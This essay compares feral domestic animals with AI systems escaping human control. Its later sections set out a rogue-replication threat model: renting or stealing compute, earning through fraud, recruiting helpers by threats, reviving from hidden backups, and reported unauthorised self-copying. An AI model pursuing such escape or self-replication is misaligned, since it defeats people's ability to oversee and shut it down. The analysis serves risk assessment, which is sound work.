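Bad luck in small groups is unlikely to explain all the sheep failures. In the earlier growth-rate example, two ewes with favourable prospects had a 56% chance of leaving no lasting descendants. Eleven such groups would all fail only about 0.2% of the time. Conditions were probably worse than in that example, or people ate more of the sheep than the records show. Yet Campbell Island, farther south, supported feral sheep for decades, perhaps because its founding flock was large.

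In *Modelling population persistence on islands*, Duncan and Forsyth (2006) found that mammals introduced to New Zealand islands were much less likely to persist on the colder, windier ones farther south. The effect of latitude differed between species, so a single climate score for all mammals would miss these differences.

### What the list of widespread mammals leaves out

Clout and Russell name 18 mammals that have established in more than 30 places. Eight are domestic, including sheep. The others are European rabbits, red deer, American mink, Indian mongooses and six rodents, including house mice and three kinds of rat. Some of the rabbits and mink also came from domestic stock.

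Domestic mammals can go feral, but the list does not show how often they succeed. If 3% of 1,000 sheep releases and half of 60 mink releases succeeded, each species would have 30 feral populations. Sheep are probably on the list partly because farmers and sailors took them almost everywhere.

The larger dataset behind the list has a similar problem. Clout and Russell started with wild mammals and added eight domestic species because they had already established feral populations, so all the domestic species they added were successes. They attribute much of the difference between animal groups to people's choices about which animals to introduce. For example, none of the more than 1,000 bat species has established outside its range, but few people have tried to introduce bats.

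Leaving out failed introductions can change even a national success rate. Bomford's 2008 list for New Zealand has 27 mammal species that established and 12 that failed, a success rate of 69%. A later comparison by Bomford and colleagues gives 88%, mainly because it leaves out species such as raccoons and chipmunks, for which nobody could confirm that people released at least two animals. The encyclopedia Te Ara gives 54 introduced species, 19 of which did not establish, for a rate of 65%.

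Leaving out doubtful releases is sensible because a single animal normally cannot found a population. But failed releases are more likely than successful ones to leave doubtful records, so the true success rate for small, poorly documented escapes is probably lower than any of these figures.

Samples are also effectively smaller than they look when they include related species, which tend to share traits. Deer have the highest proportion of successful invaders of any mammal family, at 29%, and hunters have valued many of them. Ten successful deer species are not ten independent tests of whether hoofed mammals with small litters do well. Capellini and colleagues allowed for shared ancestry and found that it mattered at every stage. This correction helps with inherited similarities, but it cannot fully separate the effects of an animal's traits from people's reasons for releasing it.

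### Time since domestication

Based on approximate dates, the species that people domesticated earliest do not consistently have the worst records of establishing feral populations, as they should if domestication gradually removed the ability to live wild. People domesticated goats, sheep, cattle and pigs about 10,000 years ago, modern horses about 4,200 years ago and chickens perhaps 3,500 years ago, and have farmed mink for less than 200 years. Pigs and mink have both gone feral widely, while chickens have done so in relatively few places. Goats and sheep were domesticated at about the same time but have different records on the Australian mainland.

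The farm animals domesticated earliest have also had the most opportunities to escape, which could hide a harmful effect of long domestication on their ability to establish feral populations. A fair test would compare lineages with similar numbers of releases and measure the time from domestication to release, not to the present. van der Geer (2018), in *Alien Species*, describes Cyprus's mouflon as descendants of imported domestic sheep that went feral. Their ancestors left human care thousands of years before the Campbell Island sheep did, yet both populations lasted.

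The traits breeders select for seem to matter more than how long a species has been domesticated. People had kept turkeys for about 2,000 years before a few decades of commercial breeding produced heavy toms that were poor at mating. Camels had been domesticated for longer than turkeys but could still breed and find food without help when their owners released them in Australia.

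## What an escaped AI system would need from people

The test for independence used for cats, dogs and pigeons also works for an AI system running outside its developer's control. The system is independent if the number of running copies would hold steady after people stopped supplying everything it uses. At present nearly all copies would stop within weeks, because power grids need constant attention and data centres often store only a day or two of fuel for their backup generators.

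An AI model is a large file of weights, the numbers it learned in training, plus software to run them. The file can sit on a disk for years, like dormant rye seed in soil, but it does nothing until a suitable computer loads it.

| Need | Who supplies it today | What lasting without people would take |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Cloud companies, other businesses, private owners | Machines that AI systems control and maintain |
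| Electricity | Power companies and their crews | AI-run power plants, grids and fuel supply |
| Cooling | Data-centre staff, water companies | Robots that service pumps, fans and chillers |
| Networks | Telecoms companies | Robots that mend cables and replace equipment |
| Money | Customers, donors or victims of fraud | None, if AI systems ran every supplier |
| Repairs | Technicians | Robots, spare parts and more robots to repair the first ones |
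| Replacement chips | Mines, chemical plants, chip factories | The same chain without human workers |

### Hardware and electricity

Kimi K2, a Chinese model that anyone has been able to download since 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. A server with eight data-centre processors of 80 gigabytes each can hold them, with some memory to spare. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars and draws up to about 10 kilowatts, roughly the average use of eight American homes. Newer models may need more, while much weaker ones run on a home computer.

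The world's data centres use several hundred terawatt-hours of electricity a year. A thousand of these servers running all year would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours before cooling, far less than 0.1% of that total. An escaped system could use this little and still need the whole industry, because a chip factory or a power grid takes a large workforce whether it serves a thousand servers or millions.

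### Living within the human economy

An escaped system could rent computing power, steal it or get it from a willing person. In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described this as the "rogue replication" threat model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) draws on METR's work to list what a system would have to do: make money, acquire computing power, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt to obstacles and security measures. All of this depends on people continuing to run power stations and make chips.

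*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instruction and, in separate work, without authorisation. But each copy needs a computer for as long as it runs.

The growth equation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a system rents servers and spends everything it earns on the next month's rent. If a server costs *c* a month and earns *r*, and a share *s* of servers avoids being shut down, then the monthly growth rate is

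λ = *s* × *r* ÷ *c*

If, for illustration, a server rents for $15,000 a month and cloud companies or the police shut down 20% of the servers each month, each server must earn $18,750 a month to keep numbers steady. If each earned $30,000, λ would be 1.6, and ten servers would become about 2,800 in a year. If each earned only its rent, λ would be 0.8, and fewer than one would be left after a year.

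Honest work might not pay enough. If anyone can download the same model, legitimate companies can sell its services for little more than the cost of running it, which keeps *r* close to *c*. A system with unusual abilities could charge more, at least until competitors caught up. Fraud might also pay better, and stolen computing power costs nothing, but both give people a reason to look for the system, which lowers *s*. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also borrows from ecology, deriving three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems.

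A system that survived this way would resemble a commensal population, because most of its suppliers would not know they were supporting it. A cloud company intends to sell computing power, but not to an AI system that no one is in charge of. The resemblance is weaker if someone deliberately runs the copies, and if that person also makes them, the system is closer to livestock than to a feral population. In either case, the system would count as food-dependent on the scale used for pigeons and street dogs, because it could replace its losses only while people kept supplying it.

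### Lasting without people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines a much harder milestone in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would have to maintain its power supply and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new data centres. It would also have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short.

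A population can depend on people because of its circumstances as well as its abilities, as some street dogs may. Cotra points out that AI systems might be able to run power plants while people still did the work, and that if everyone then died, the systems might not get robots built in time to save the grid.

Even with unlimited electricity, the machines would wear out. If 10% of processors failed each year and nothing replaced them, about 35% would still work after ten years and 12% after 20. The hardware's λ would be 0.9, however fast the software copied itself. Cotra notes that AI systems could at first improve their code to fit more copies on the same machines. One doubling in efficiency would make up for between six and seven years of these losses, but such improvements eventually run out. A population of AI systems therefore could not last without people unless it could make chips.

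Estimates differ on how long AI systems will depend on people. In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee discuss the reasons for this gap in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

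Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies, and estimates that roughly 10,000 humanoid robots are now made each year. If production doubled every year, the total built would pass five million in the ninth year, 100 million in the fourteenth and a billion in the seventeenth. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million to a billion affordable robots, which is consistent with yearly doubling. Much of the disagreement is thus about how many robots are necessary and whether today's models are good enough to count as the starting point.

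Lee also stresses durability. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is of little use, and five million such robots would need 260 million repairs a year. Lee watched a company's sidewalk delivery robots work well in a trial, but found six years later that they had spread much less than expected, partly because of maintenance and thin profits.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra calls them "not very useful right now" and mainly blames the AI that controls them. Lee blames their bodies too, especially their hands, which lack the many touch sensors that let a person pick something up without crushing it. Cotra mentions Google DeepMind videos of robots coping with slight changes in their surroundings, and would expect a longer wait if that technology stopped improving. Reliability matters more in a factory without people, because no worker is there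 to fix occasional failures.

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs and pay people to do the rest. Those people would be scattered, because a mine in Chile needs someone on site. Workers also know much that isn't written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

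Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this unwritten knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. The first argument is convincing for chip factories but less so for the thousands of obscure suppliers behind them, where automation is less profitable. For those suppliers, Cotra's forecast depends mostly on learning by trial and error and on general-purpose robots. AI has been improving fast enough to make ten years seem possible, but factories, mines and power lines take longer to change than software, so Lee has good reason to doubt the date.

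Cotra guesses that AI systems currently need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how that number falls. Tracking the number would be more useful than a yes-or-no test of whether AI systems still need people. If a few thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces could do the remaining work under AI direction, a system might recruit them by paying, persuading or threatening them. Lee thinks this arrangement would need far more people, probably tens of millions, but could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything.

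Besides robots, Cotra considers tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which very capable AI systems might design. Lee does not rule these out but thinks they could take decades.

### Domesticated AI and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI with domesticated animals. People decide which AI systems to develop and keep, and can favour obedient ones, so competition between systems need not produce selfish traits. They agree that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

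Müller, Steels and Szathmáry find the comparison with livestock too reassuring. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their argument that animal breeding has left people in control of reproduction, whereas selecting AI for intelligence will make it better at deceiving people and escaping control. Poultry and cattle support the point about animal breeding. Hens that never brood and turkeys that need insemination are easier to control than their ancestors. AI developers, by contrast, want systems that can finish long tasks unsupervised, which is more like breeding hens to find their own food and hatch their own chicks.

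Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill does not automatically bring a drive to escape. But the example is weaker evidence about systems that use the internet, write software and spend money, because a chess program can do none of these things.

Boudry also argues that a market with many developers and users resembles medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs for their own purposes. That seems right as long as people choose which copies to run. If copies paid for their own servers, the ones that earned most and avoided shutdown would become more common regardless of what people wanted. Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that AI is further from this point than Müller and colleagues suggest. They reply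 that nobody can be confident about the timing, partly because AI companies disclose so little, and that the possible harm justifies acting early. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Boudry also supports measures against self-replicating AI and thinks some systems will probably go feral eventually.

### Where the comparison with animals fails

Animals and crops need at least a season to reproduce, but copying a 500-gigabyte AI model over a one-gigabit connection takes about an hour. Because the copy is exact and needs no mate, a single copy can found a population with no risk of inbreeding or of ending up with only one sex, two problems that threaten small groups of animals.

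Exact copying also gives every copy the same weaknesses, so a method that detects one may detect them all, and natural selection has no differences to act on. But an AI system would not have to wait for mutations. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI could pass on what it had learned and deliberately improve itself, so it could change within a single "generation".

An escaped AI system that was losing its servers could plan ahead and rent others, or persuade someone to help, whereas feral camels in a drought must walk to another waterhole. This makes λ harder to predict from past losses, because the system may respond to whatever caused them.

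In other ways AI is worse placed than any feral animal to survive without people. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay points out that there is no such thing as wild AI. Feral pigs and pigeons descend from animals that lived without people for millions of years, and they keep many of the abilities that made this possible. AI has no wild ancestor to inherit from or cross with. Goats released on an island can also eat the shrubs already growing there, while AI needs processors and regulated electricity, which exist only where people have put them.

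### Why dependence does not make removal easy

People could stop an escaped AI system that depends on their supplies by cutting those supplies off, but they need many of the same supplies themselves. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses to a system that has spread around the world and threatens humanity.

Vermeer's first option for stopping a rogue AI system is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Many computers might survive even where power lines failed, because a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to a tenth. Other nuclear states could also mistake the detonations for an attack. The second option, shutting down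 the internet, would severely disrupt essential services and probably miss some of the network, because it has many alternative routes. The third, specialised AI that hunts the rogue system, would do less damage but is speculative and might itself escape control.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which players acted as senior US officials during a huge cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. But the scenario assumed that the agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, so the players' opinions are weak evidence of how likely such a spread is.

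Both studies concern the worst case. Vermeer leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, which would suit a system confined to a few known sites.

Boudry expects feral AI to be hard to eradicate but not catastrophic, like computer viruses, which defenders have contained for decades without eliminating them. Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That offers some reassurance, but only while AI systems depend on people, since a system that killed its suppliers would soon stop running. Even a dependent system could do great harm without causing human extinction.

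Müller and colleagues warn that incomplete control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. A simpler problem is that an AI system could return from a single forgotten backup, whereas the feral pig population in Fulton County, Illinois, was gone once control teams had killed the last pigs. A backup uses no electricity and gives no sign of its presence until someone, or another AI system, runs it.
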